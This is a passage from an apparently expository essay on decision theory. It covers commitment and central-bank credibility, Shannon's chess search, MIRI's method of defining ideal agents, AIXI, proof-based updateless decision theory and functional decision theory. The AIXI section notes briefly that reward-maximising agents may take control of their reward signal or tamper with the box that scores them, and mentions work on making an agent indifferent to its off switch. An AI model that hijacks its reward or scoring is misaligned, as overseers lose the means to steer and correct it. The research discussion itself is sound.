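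Binding and reputation both make the promised act the best one available when the time comes. The law or the hitman attaches a penalty to breaking the promise, or removes the option altogether. Reputation leaves the agent worse off in later years if it breaks the promise, so it works only if the agent cares about those years and other people can see what it did. Kavka and Parfit don't object to keeping a promise in either case. Kavka's billionaire forbids binding in the contract, and he rules out reputation by making his offer only once. That leaves plain resolve, where the agent keeps to the plan although breaking it would be better from that point on. The record of independent central banks is evidence about binding, so even a perfect record wouldn't show whether to drink the toxin.

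McCallum thought resolve was enough for a central bank to keep to its plan. The bank can see that trying to surprise people every year gets it nothing, so it can stop trying. This is close to what Gauthier and McClennen recommend, and it has the same difficulty. In any given year the bank would still do better by breaking its word, but people have to believe it won't.

Resolve leads to larger losses until the public believes the central bank will keep to its plan. In the model, when people expect 4% inflation, choosing zero means a loss of 16, twice the loss from choosing 4%. The United States went through something similar after 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker set out to end high inflation without any new law to bind it. Inflation fell from over 13% in 1980 to under 4% in 1983, while unemployment rose above 10%. Volcker may have been resolute in McClennen's sense, or he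 may have judged that the later benefits of a reputation would outweigh the harm of a recession. To tell which, we would need a governor who kept inflation down in what everyone knew was the final year, with no successor to benefit from the reputation, like the farmer who helps with the harvest before he leaves for Florida.

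## Perfect chess: defining the ideal before building an approximation

The best rule for the central bank was easy to state because the model had one equation and two kinds of year. In most real problems, nobody can compute the best policy, and often nobody can even write it down. Designers usually build something that works fairly well and then improve it. Soares and Fallenstein think that when bad decisions could be catastrophic, designers should define the best decision first. Defenders of defining the ideal first often point to the history of computer chess.

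In the 1830s Johann Maelzel toured the United States with a chess-playing figure dressed as a Turk, which appeared to run on clockwork but was operated by a player hidden in its cabinet. In his 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Edgar Allan Poe explained how someone could hide there, but he also tried to prove that no machine could play chess. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from any other, and different spectators would advise different moves. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed in advance, he added, its opponent's free choices would interrupt them.

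Poe was right that a hidden person was playing, but wrong that a machine couldn't play chess. A program can list the possible moves, compare them, and use the result to decide what to do next. History of Information, a reference website, connects Poe's discussion with conditional branching, a machine's ability to choose its next operation based on the result of the last one.

### Working backward from the end of the game

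Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could in principle play perfectly. From the current position it lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends. Each line must end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make the game a draw. The machine scores each final position as +1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. It then works backward, taking the highest value when White is to move and the lowest when Black is.

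Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the game then ends:

| White's move | Results of Black's three replies | Value if Black replies as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | +1, +1, −1 | −1 |
| C | 0, −1, +1 | −1 |

White should play A, so the position is worth 0. If Black had to choose, one move earlier, between this position and one worth +1, Black would choose this one, so the earlier position is also worth 0. The machine repeats this reasoning until it reaches the actual position on the board. This is the same backward induction that solved the Lake District walker's problem, except that an opponent makes half the choices.

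Nobody could run this program. Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side has about 10¹²⁰ variations. He said that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries.

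Shannon concluded that designing a machine to play perfect chess was not the practical problem. He wanted a "tolerably good" player, and most of his paper is about how to build one.

### What chess programs kept

Shannon kept the tree and still alternated between taking the highest and lowest values, but stopped after a few moves and estimated the value of each position reached. His sample formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White is a rook ahead but has two more weak pawns and ten fewer legal moves than Black, the estimate is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

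Shannon's type A program would search every line to a fixed depth, which was slow. Looking ahead three moves by each side meant evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one position per microsecond. He preferred a type B program, which would examine fewer lines but follow captures and checks until the position was quiet. One chess master in an experiment by Adriaan de Groot had examined only 44 positions before choosing a move.

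Programmers later found a way to skip lines without changing the answer, called alpha–beta pruning. Suppose a program working through the table has found that A is worth 0 and B is worth −1. If it then finds that Black's first reply to C gives a draw, it can ignore the other two replies, because C cannot be worth more than 0. With 30 legal moves per turn and three moves by each side, pruning can reduce the number of final positions examined from 729 million to about 54,000 if the program tries the best moves first.

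According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, still far too few to search the full tree.

Shannon noticed that if an imperfect program always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who beats it once can replay the game and win every time. He suggested that the program choose at random between moves of nearly equal value. A perfect player doesn't need to do this, because even an opponent who knows all its moves in advance can't find a mistake to exploit. So the best act and the best policy can differ for an approximation, even in a game where they agree for a perfect player.

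### What the argument claims

Soares drew a general argument from this history in a 2015 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he and Fallenstein worked. A program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one. So if someone can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, a faster computer won't help them, because they don't understand some part of the problem. Poe was in this position, but Shannon could describe a perfect player, even though no computer of his time could run it.

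In one sense, though, Poe knew what the problem was, because he could recognise checkmate. But he had no way to define a good move in the middle of a game. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, say that a chess programmer needs a description in terms of trees and backtracking as well as a definition of checkmate. There are also clearly stated problems that no program can solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The argument therefore works only if an exact definition counts as a solution in principle, even if no computer could carry it out.

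Defenders of such a definition make three claims for it, and chess supports some better than others. One is that the ideal defines success. Shannon's tree gives every position a true value, which is what programmers' formulas estimate. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, programmers have computed these values by working backward from checkmate, and can check a program's moves against them. However, the values assume a perfect opponent. In the table, if Black replied at random, B would have an average value of 1/3 and A would still be worth 0, so White would do better on average with B, even though B loses against perfect play.

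Another claim is that the ideal guides design. The game tree guided the design of almost every strong chess program before the era of learned players, though it was not always necessary. Shannon mentions a machine that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could force checkmate with a king and rook against a king by following explicit rules for that ending, without searching the game.

The third claim is that the ideal justifies confidence in a heuristic, or practical shortcut. This holds for alpha–beta pruning, which provably gives the same value as a full search to the same depth. But Shannon's definition of perfect play doesn't show that a bishop is worth three pawns, so programmers have to test such estimates in actual games.

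Chess programs are safe to test because they can lose a thousand games without hurting anyone. Soares and Fallenstein worry about systems whose first serious mistake could be a disaster. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates natural selection to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The researchers could not have discovered this possibility in a simulation without radio waves. Tests can therefore miss something important, but a definition of a good oscillator would also have left this out unless it covered the circuit's surroundings.

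### A computer the size of Jupiter

In an essay for MIRI, Soares explores what a definition of good decisions would have to include by imagining a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet, factories and laboratories. Its only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. It may use any method and take apart anything to get the carbon. Soares says we still wouldn't know how to program it.

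If we replace the diamonds with an indestructible box that shows the computer pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers, we do know, in principle, how to write a program that gets high scores. The program treats every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen. It weights the remaining hypotheses, favoring shorter ones, and uses them to predict the score for each sequence of actions. It then chooses the sequence with the highest expected score.

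The program never has to inspect the contents of a hypothesis, because it only uses the predicted score. Because only the score matters, the box must also be indestructible. If the computer could open the box, its best plan would probably be to make the box give the highest score whatever the answer.

A diamond-maker can't work this way, because it receives no diamond score. It has to model the world, predict what each plan would lead to, and find the carbon atoms in each prediction. But a hypothesis about the world might be millions of lines of code that correctly predict a camera's output without any part labelled "carbon". Even if someone found the right part, the diamond-maker might later replace the atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons, and it would still have to recognise diamond.

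Soares uses this contrast to divide open problems in AI into two groups. Some have a known solution in principle but none that works in practice, as chess did in 1950. For others, like making diamonds, nobody has a solution even in principle. MIRI chose to work on the second group. He admits that the division is imperfect, and having a brute-force solution is a poor guide to how much work remains, since Deep Blue's victory came 47 years after Shannon's paper.

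### AIXI, an ideal that someone wrote down

The method for getting high scores from a box is close to AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a definition of an ideal agent in an unknown world. At each step the agent sends out an act and receives an observation and a reward. It prefers the policy π with the highest

V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(π, q)

where *q* ranges over programs that might be generating its observations, ℓ(q) is the length of *q* in bits, and R(π, q) is the total reward that π would earn, up to some future date, if *q* were the world. As observations arrive, the agent discards the programs that would have produced something else.

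Suppose two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The first has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Going left earns 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, for an expected payoff of 0.8. Going right earns 0.5 in the first world and 1 in the second, for an expected payoff of 0.6, so the agent goes left. The weights don't depend on the agent's policy, and the payoff in each world depends only on the acts the agent performs, so the best act and the best policy agree, as in the umbrella case.

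AIXI achieves this partly by assuming a boundary between the agent and the world that only acts, observations and rewards cross. The agent's thinking takes no time, and nothing in the world can damage its hardware or read its program. Every *q* is a program a computer could run, but AIXI is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. AIXI also maximises the reward signal, which may not be what its designer wanted. Soares and Fallenstein expect agents that do well by this standard to find ways to take control of the signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

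AIXI also depends heavily on the programming language used to measure a program's length, since the length can vary between languages. If another language left the first program at 10 bits but made the second 8 bits long, their probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.8. Going left would then be worth 0.2 and going right 0.9, so the agent would go right. Hutter's theory allows any universal language, meaning one that can express every program. More evidence often reduces the difference between languages, but an agent may never collect the evidence it needs.

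Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, as long as the policy keeps earning some reward. To see how, suppose an agent earns 0.1 a day by staying in its room and would earn 1 a day outside, but gives 95% probability to a hypothesis on which leaving means earning nothing forever. The agent then expects only 0.05 a day from leaving, so it stays. Staying never tests the hypothesis, so the agent never leaves.

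Leike and Hutter also examined Pareto optimality, which doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter showed that when all computable worlds are included, so is every other policy. This is because for any policy, there is a world that rewards its choices and punishes all others, much like Schwarz's demon who punishes one-boxers. AIXI does score highest on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages performance across worlds, but only if the measure uses the same weights as AIXI. The result is then true by construction, as was the result that policy selection maximises ex ante value.

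AIXI therefore defines success only relative to a prior, and the theory doesn't determine which prior to choose. Hutter's exact definition was still useful because it let him and Leike prove that AIXI had these faults, with no room for dispute over what "optimal" meant.

Researchers have since weakened the boundary around the agent. Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) mentions work that year on a class of agents broad enough to include the ideal agents that reason about it, so that each can give some probability to what the others actually do. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor extended this to a wide range of games, including some whose rules the players don't know at the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published the same year by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, described agents that predict their own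 acts as well as their observations. Such an agent can learn that another player reasons as it does and cooperate for that reason, somewhat as an EDT agent cooperates with its copy. This work helps agents predict one another, but it doesn't solve the diamond-maker's problem of finding carbon atoms in its model.

### Putting a name in place of an answer

A formula can look like a solution in principle without being one. Suppose someone in Poe's time had written G(m) for the true goodness of a move *m* and said that a machine should play the move with the highest G. This would be correct but useless for building the machine, since it gives no way to find G.

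Soares and Fallenstein point out a similar problem in decision theory. Defining the best decision as the act with the highest expected utility is less complete than it seems, because a deterministic program in a deterministic world will perform exactly one act. The definition also has to specify which other acts were available and what the world would have been like if the program had taken one of them. EDT and CDT give different answers, and Soares and Fallenstein accept neither.

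The usual safeguard is to ask for a program that an unlimited computer could run, or at least a definition as exact as AIXI's. If its author reaches a line they can't write, they have found the part they don't understand. This can be useful even when nobody knows how to complete the line. In remarks that Soares quotes, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI's off switch. People had joked that holding the switch might be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong then tried to define preferences that would make an agent indifferent to someone pressing it. Yudkowsky says the proposal completely failed but was still progress, because other researchers could see exactly what remained to be solved.

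### Coming closer and doing worse

A correct ideal can also mislead someone who can meet only part of it. In their 1956 general theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, it may be better to violate the others as well.

Suppose a factory has a monopoly on a product. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $40 of damage to a river, and customers will buy Q units at a price of 100 − Q dollars. Production should continue until the last unit is worth $60 to its buyer, which happens at 40 units. The monopolist ignores the river but restricts production to keep the price up, and its most profitable output is also 40 units. The combined gain to customers and the factory, minus the damage, is then $800. Competition is part of the ideal, but if the government introduces it without doing anything about pollution,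 the price falls to $20, production rises to 80 units, and the net gain falls to zero.

Chess programs can have the same problem. A program that looks only at its own next move might take a defended pawn with its queen because the capture raises its estimate by 1, and then lose the queen. A crude rule against capturing with the queen would have done better in that position, even though the full ideal considers every capture. Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau found artificial games in which searching deeper with an imperfect estimate consistently leads to worse decisions, though deeper search usually helps in ordinary chess.

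A reviewer said that real agents would mostly use heuristics, so a problem about agents that prove theorems would probably not matter. Soares replied that if heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work very well either. This is a reasonable argument for looking for faults in an ideal, but an approximation of a faulty ideal can still work, because two faults can cancel out, as the monopoly and the pollution did. A good approximation of part of a faultless ideal may also fail. Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by including the machine's limits in the definition of the best program, as research on bounded optimality does.

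### The reviews of 2016

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked this reviewer and eleven others to assess recent MIRI papers. Four of the twelve were its technical advisers and eight came from outside. All were anonymous, and Soares published replies to their comments. The papers he discusses were about proof and uncertainty, so the reviews are better evidence about MIRI's method than about whether an agent should select policies.

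One criticism was that the results described behaviour in the limit, while real machines have to stop thinking. The paper *Inductive Coherence* defined a property that ensures a reasoner eventually recognises certain mathematical patterns. A reviewer pointed out that a system with this property could be dangerous if it had limited computing time, because it might be certain of something false that it hadn't proved, as long as more computing would correct the mistake. The reviewer also noted that a system could be safe without the property if it was suitably uncertain about what it couldn't prove. This is a second-best problem, since the property is desirable for an unlimited reasoner but may not protect anyone who uses a limited one.

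The reviewer preferred research on whether a particular system behaves reasonably. For example, Q-learning, a widely used method for learning from rewards, tends to overestimate how good situations are. A variant called double Q-learning reduces this error and improved the performance of larger systems. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but thought other researchers would do it without MIRI. He said MIRI was trying to fill basic gaps in the theory of good reasoning, not to build perfect systems.

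Another reviewer complained that an algorithm in the same paper would take far too long to run. Soares answered that earlier ideals for learning from evidence were uncomputable, so even an impractically slow algorithm was progress. This answer is fair if the aim is to define ideal reasoning, but it gives an engineer no reason to expect a fast version.

Soares agreed with the reviewers that two of the papers were not very impressive on their own, and that people would probably build advanced systems without a principled understanding of how they reasoned. He disagreed with the advisers about how hard it would be to make such systems safe and whether basic research could change which kind of system came first.

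One of the two papers described a reasoner that respected logical relations between claims, and the other described one that learned from patterns in the outputs of programs. The simplest methods for doing these things were incompatible, and trying to combine them led MIRI's researchers to logical induction. Demski later used logical induction to choose a policy before finishing a calculation. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, and cited a very positive outside review of the logical induction paper as one reason for the larger grant.

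### Machines that learned without the definition

Large language models are a more serious challenge to the method than any of the reviews. Their builders adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, then train it further on human ratings and other rewards. The models can write software, answer questions and carry out plans, even though their builders did not begin by defining an ideal decision.

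This doesn't refute Soares's division of problems. In 2015 he listed answering questions in ordinary language among the problems that we could solve by brute force if an indestructible box scored the answers. Text prediction also had an ideal, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964 and AIXI builds on. So some of the models' success is at tasks that people already knew how to do in principle.

It does count against the claim that designers aren't ready to build useful decision-makers until they can define the best decision. Soares and Fallenstein had allowed for this in 2014, when they said that practice often comes before theory and that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might even surpass human intelligence. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum possible efficiency of a heat engine in 1824.

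AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, but it still searched a tree of possible moves. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that played fast online games at grandmaster level without searching. The ideal still influenced its training, because the network learned from position evaluations by Stockfish, a program that does search.

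Success of this kind is weaker evidence about safety. A model that does well in a million tests will probably do well in similar cases. But the tests don't show why it succeeds, and they may leave out something that matters later, as a simulation of the oscillator would have left out radio waves. Nobody has yet shown that an ideal decision theory would solve this problem for a learned model. To apply the theory, someone would have to show that the model's internal calculations approximate it, and Soares and Fallenstein said from the start that this step had to wait for practical systems.

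MIRI no longer gives this research priority. In 2018 it announced new lines of research that it would mostly keep private, and at the end of 2020 it reported that they had largely failed. In early 2024 it said it would concentrate on policy and public communication, because it thought research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year it stopped supporting its team working on the foundations of agency. This is a judgement about time more than a refutation of the method, but the method is not much help if it takes longer than its users have.

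Soares and Fallenstein considered what to do if practical systems arrived before the theory was finished. An AI could work out which decision theory people would have chosen after thinking for longer, but people would first have to trust it to do this well. They could also settle for causal decision theory (CDT) as good enough, but would then have to say which part of a physical machine counts as its act. CDT treats an act as a single thing that the agent can set, whereas a real computer's act comes from many transistors, some of which may overheat while it is deciding.

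## Proof-based updateless decision theory: an ideal procedure written out

Anyone who ranks acts by their physical effects has to decide which part of a machine is the act. Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this question by treating a choice as the output of a program, wherever that program runs. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Soares and Fallenstein later turned it into a five-line procedure exact enough to check for faults.

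### A choice as the output of a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensor readings, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program, P, which runs S in one or more places. To evaluate Y, S works out how P would run if S returned Y on input X. Every part of P that calls S on X would then receive Y, as would any part that instead calls a differently written program that always gives the same output as S.

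In the counterfactual mugging, P runs S if the coin lands tails and runs the predictor's model of S if it lands heads. S still cares about both branches of P after it sees tails, so it pays if it thinks the model is accurate enough.

An agent of this kind can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw S must give the probability that the ball will be red. It scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to report the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent who updated on each draw would give the same answers. As in the umbrella case, the best policy and the best acts agree because the predictions don't affect the draws.

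The 2009 version evaluated outputs only for the input S had actually received, which causes trouble when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies of S receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each wins $10 only if one answers "A" and the other "B". A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer either letter. Dai corrected this in 2010 by having S choose a complete rule, such as "A for 1, B for 2", before looking at its input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a rule *f* as

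EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where *E* ranges over the ways the world-programs might run, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is the probability of *E* if S implements *f*.

UDT thus combines policy selection with the idea that one choice settles the output of every instance of the program, which an agent also needs to resist retro blackmail. But Dai had no method for calculating M. He assumed the agent had a "mathematical intuition" that supplied the probabilities, and listed this as an open problem.

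### The procedure

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a version of updateless decision theory that uses proofs instead of intuition. It needs complete descriptions of two programs. A() returns the agent's policy. E() computes what happens in the environment, including anything copies of A() do, and returns the outcome. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do.

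```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy p:
        if a proof exists that "A() = p implies E() = o":
            return p
return the policy that comes first in the alphabet
```

Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to retro blackmail. For simplicity, they leave out the agent's chance to rewrite itself. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are "pay" and "refuse". A() is the procedure itself. This definition isn't circular, because a program can contain a full description of its own code.

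1. The procedure starts with the best outcome, 0, and the policy "pay". If A() returns "pay", so does the researcher's copy. He releases the virus and the agent loses 100, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0.
2. It then tries "refuse" with the same outcome. If A() returns "refuse", so does the copy, and the researcher leaves the virus alone. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, and the procedure returns "refuse".

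The procedure stops before it reaches the payoffs of −100 and −150. A CDT agent would have held the copy's output fixed while varying its own, but a proof can't vary one without the other when the agent and its copy are the same program. The procedure also cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It finds no proof that either act leads to the best payoff of 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2.

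The procedure doesn't need the agent's location as an input. Even if the researcher had translated the code into another programming language, a proof could show that the two versions always give the same output.

### Why it needn't run on a computer

A computer can list all possible proofs in order of length, so it will eventually find any proof that exists. But if there is no proof, the search never ends. In the blackmail example, a computer would get stuck on the first step, looking for a proof that paying leads to 0. Completing the search requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

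Soares and Fallenstein think this is forgivable, because they want to define the best policy and aren't proposing a practical algorithm. Shannon's full chess tree was also impossible to search in practice, but it still defined perfect play. An engineer could limit the search to proofs of, say, a million lines, with the full procedure as the ideal to approximate. More seriously, the procedure can give wrong answers even with an oracle.

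### Where the definition fails

The procedure requires a proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome, and such a proof may not exist when the outcome depends on chance. In evidential blackmail, each policy has two possible outcomes, depending on whether there is a scandal, so neither provably leads to a particular one. The procedure therefore reaches its last line and returns "pay", because P comes before R. Paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for the other policy.

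We could fix this example by having E() return the expected loss. There would then be a proof that refusing leads to −0.6, and the procedure would choose to refuse. But this works only if somebody can write down all the probabilities, including those of mathematical facts that the agent hasn't worked out.

A good policy may also lead to a definite outcome that nobody can prove. Soares and Fallenstein expect this when other agents are searching for proofs about what the procedure will do. Suppose another agent will cooperate only if its own search finds nothing. The procedure may then need to prove that some statement has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that one statement has no proof would show that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

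The most damaging failure occurs in a problem without chance or other agents. The policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a one-line program that always returns Low. If the procedure tries Med before High, it outputs Med as the best policy available to this agent.

The trouble comes from the meaning of "implies" in logic, where "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. The agent never returns Med, so "A() = Med implies E() = 3" and "A() = Med implies E() = 2" are both true, and Peano arithmetic can prove both. The procedure looks for the best outcome first, finds the proof that Med leads to 3, and stops.

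### When the procedure evaluates itself

This can't happen when A() is the procedure itself. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose there were a proof that the procedure won't return Med. Then there would also be a proof that Med leads to the best outcome, so the procedure would return either Med or a policy it had tried earlier.

If it returned Med, arithmetic would have proved something false, which we assume it can't do. So it must return an earlier policy, because it found a proof that this policy leads to the best outcome. Since it does return that policy, the best outcome follows. The only other possibility is that no proof rules out any policy, in which case the empty implications that caused the error aren't available.

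The result protects an agent that uses the procedure to make its own decisions, but it doesn't help a designer evaluate another program. Arithmetic can prove the output of any program that finishes by writing out its steps, so it can also prove that the program doesn't return anything else. Even in the blackmail example, the procedure gives the wrong answer if A() is a simple program that always refuses. Arithmetic then proves that A() doesn't return "pay", and therefore that paying leads to 0, so the procedure recommends paying.

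A definition of the best decision is supposed to help designers judge the programs they build, including one that always returns Low. Shannon's tree can be used to find the right move even for a player who always moves the same pawn. One could object that a program that always returns Low has no other options and so can't choose wrongly. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

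### A game where better prediction loses

Soares and Fallenstein discuss another awkward case from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an agent that uses the procedure each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so the human writes 9, expecting the agent to adapt. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

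A much simpler program that always wrote 5 would have done better. If the human knew the program did this, the human would write 5 too, and each would receive $5.

It is hard to say what the procedure should have done instead. Once the human is going to write 9, the best reply is 1. The agent would get more only if the human's number depended on the agent's, but the human worked out only that the agent would adjust, not what it would write. The agent loses because it treats the human's decision as fixed while the human doesn't treat the agent's that way, not because of a mistake in the search for proofs. An agent can lose a commitment race for the same reason.

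### What would happen if a program did something else

The procedure must be able to represent that if the one-line program had returned Med, the outcome would have been 2, not 3. This is a logical counterfactual, a supposition that a fixed program returns an output it doesn't in fact return. Philosophers call suppositions about impossible things counterpossibles.

People seem able to reason about some of them. Computer scientists can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, which roughly means that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most believe that P doesn't equal NP. If someone proved this, the description would still seem right, even though the supposition that P equals NP would then be contradictory and logically imply anything.

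Conditional probability doesn't solve the problem. If the agent is certain it won't return Med, the probability of each outcome given Med is undefined. A designer could add a little randomness so that every act has some chance, but the agent might then draw the wrong conclusion from the rare cases. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the best act only when cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes the best act, it has probably been damaged and would pay to be reset, so the act looks bad even though it didn't cause the damage.

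The alternative to proofs is to use a graph, as in Judea Pearl's method for causal reasoning, where each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, one sets its node to a value, ignores whatever would normally determine that value, and recalculates everything further along the arrows. A graph for UDT would also have a node for the agent's program, with arrows to every place where the program's output matters. This approach handles chance easily.

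The difficulty is drawing the graph. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. If an arrow links the agent's program to the other player, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. Without the arrow, it defects. Finding exact copies of the program wouldn't reveal this link. The other player may also rely on a rough model of the agent, or run a program that tends to agree with the agent's without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein give no general rule for deciding which of these connections should get an arrow.

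### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares built functional decision theory (FDT) on the graph. In their notation, P is the agent's probabilities, G the graph, x what the agent has observed and V the utility. The agent performs the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where "do" means setting a node and recalculating what follows from it. For CDT, the node would represent the agent's physical act. For FDT, it represents the output of the agent's decision function, so anything that depends on this output changes with it, including a forecast made yesterday. The agent also uses its observations differently. Under CDT, it updates its probabilities on x, while under FDT, x only determines which node it sets. The formula evaluates acts to keep things simple, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that evaluates whole policies.

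They call the relation behind the arrows subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe don't affect each other, but both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because their outputs depend on the same sum. If both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on a shared fact in this way, so painting one green would leave the other pink.

This distinction lets an FDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in Susan's case, because the predictor models the agent's decision and the lesion doesn't. Yudkowsky had defended this combination by imagining a CDT agent who can make binding commitments. This agent would commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made, but would see no point in committing not to smoke.

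In a case based on an example of Parfit's, FDT does better than both CDT and EDT. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if she expects them to pay her $1,000 on arrival. Her judgement is right 99% of the time, and dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Passengers who follow CDT or EDT would keep their money once in town, so she usually leaves them behind, and their expected loss is $990,000. An FDT agent would pay, so the expected loss is only $10,990.

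*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The title refers to a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death will go to the city listed in his book, which almost always matches where the man will be. The man can stay or travel overnight to Aleppo. Suppose surviving is worth 1,000 and the journey is worth −1. If p is the man's probability that the book lists Damascus, then under CDT staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 1,000p − 1. Fleeing is better when p is above 0.5005, so expecting to stay gives him a reason to leave, and expecting to leave gives him a reason to stay. An FDT agent assumes that the book will match its decision either way, so it stays and avoids the journey.

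All these results depend on having the right graph. Yudkowsky and Soares assume someone supplies it, and say that learning it from observation may be the theory's largest open problem.

### The critics

Schwarz thinks this gap may be worse than it looks. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, which it doesn't, the opaque box would be both empty and full, and would contain a round square.

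If the agent keeps its confidence in basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes, its probabilities no longer satisfy the usual rules. It is also unclear what else should change under that supposition, including whether FDT would give different answers in other problems if it gave a different answer in this one. If it would, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of some other act in another problem.

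William MacAskill's 2019 critique of FDT adds a case in which you must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will kill you if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. She would have put no bomb there if she had expected you to take the left box, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking the left box. This is the best policy unless your life is worth more than $10²⁶ to you, because people who take the left box almost never find a bomb there. In this case, though, you have found one, and MacAskill holds that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

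One defender of FDT replied that this principle rules out some good bets. Suppose a reliable predictor offers to toss a coin, paying you $2 if you win and taking $1 if you lose, but she will pay only if she expects that you would pay if you lost. The bet is worth 50 cents on average if you would pay. But under MacAskill's principle you would refuse to pay once you had lost, as in the counterfactual mugging, so you never win anything. The reply shows that following the principle means giving up the gains from such bets, but someone who thinks you should avoid the bomb can accept that.

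Another of MacAskill's objections seems harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on when we evaluate the choice. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The calculator is computing the same thing as ours if the sign means "positive" there, and something different if it means "negative". Nothing inside the machine determines what the sign means. So whether two machines run the same program may depend on how people interpret their outputs, and it is odd for the right decision to depend on that.

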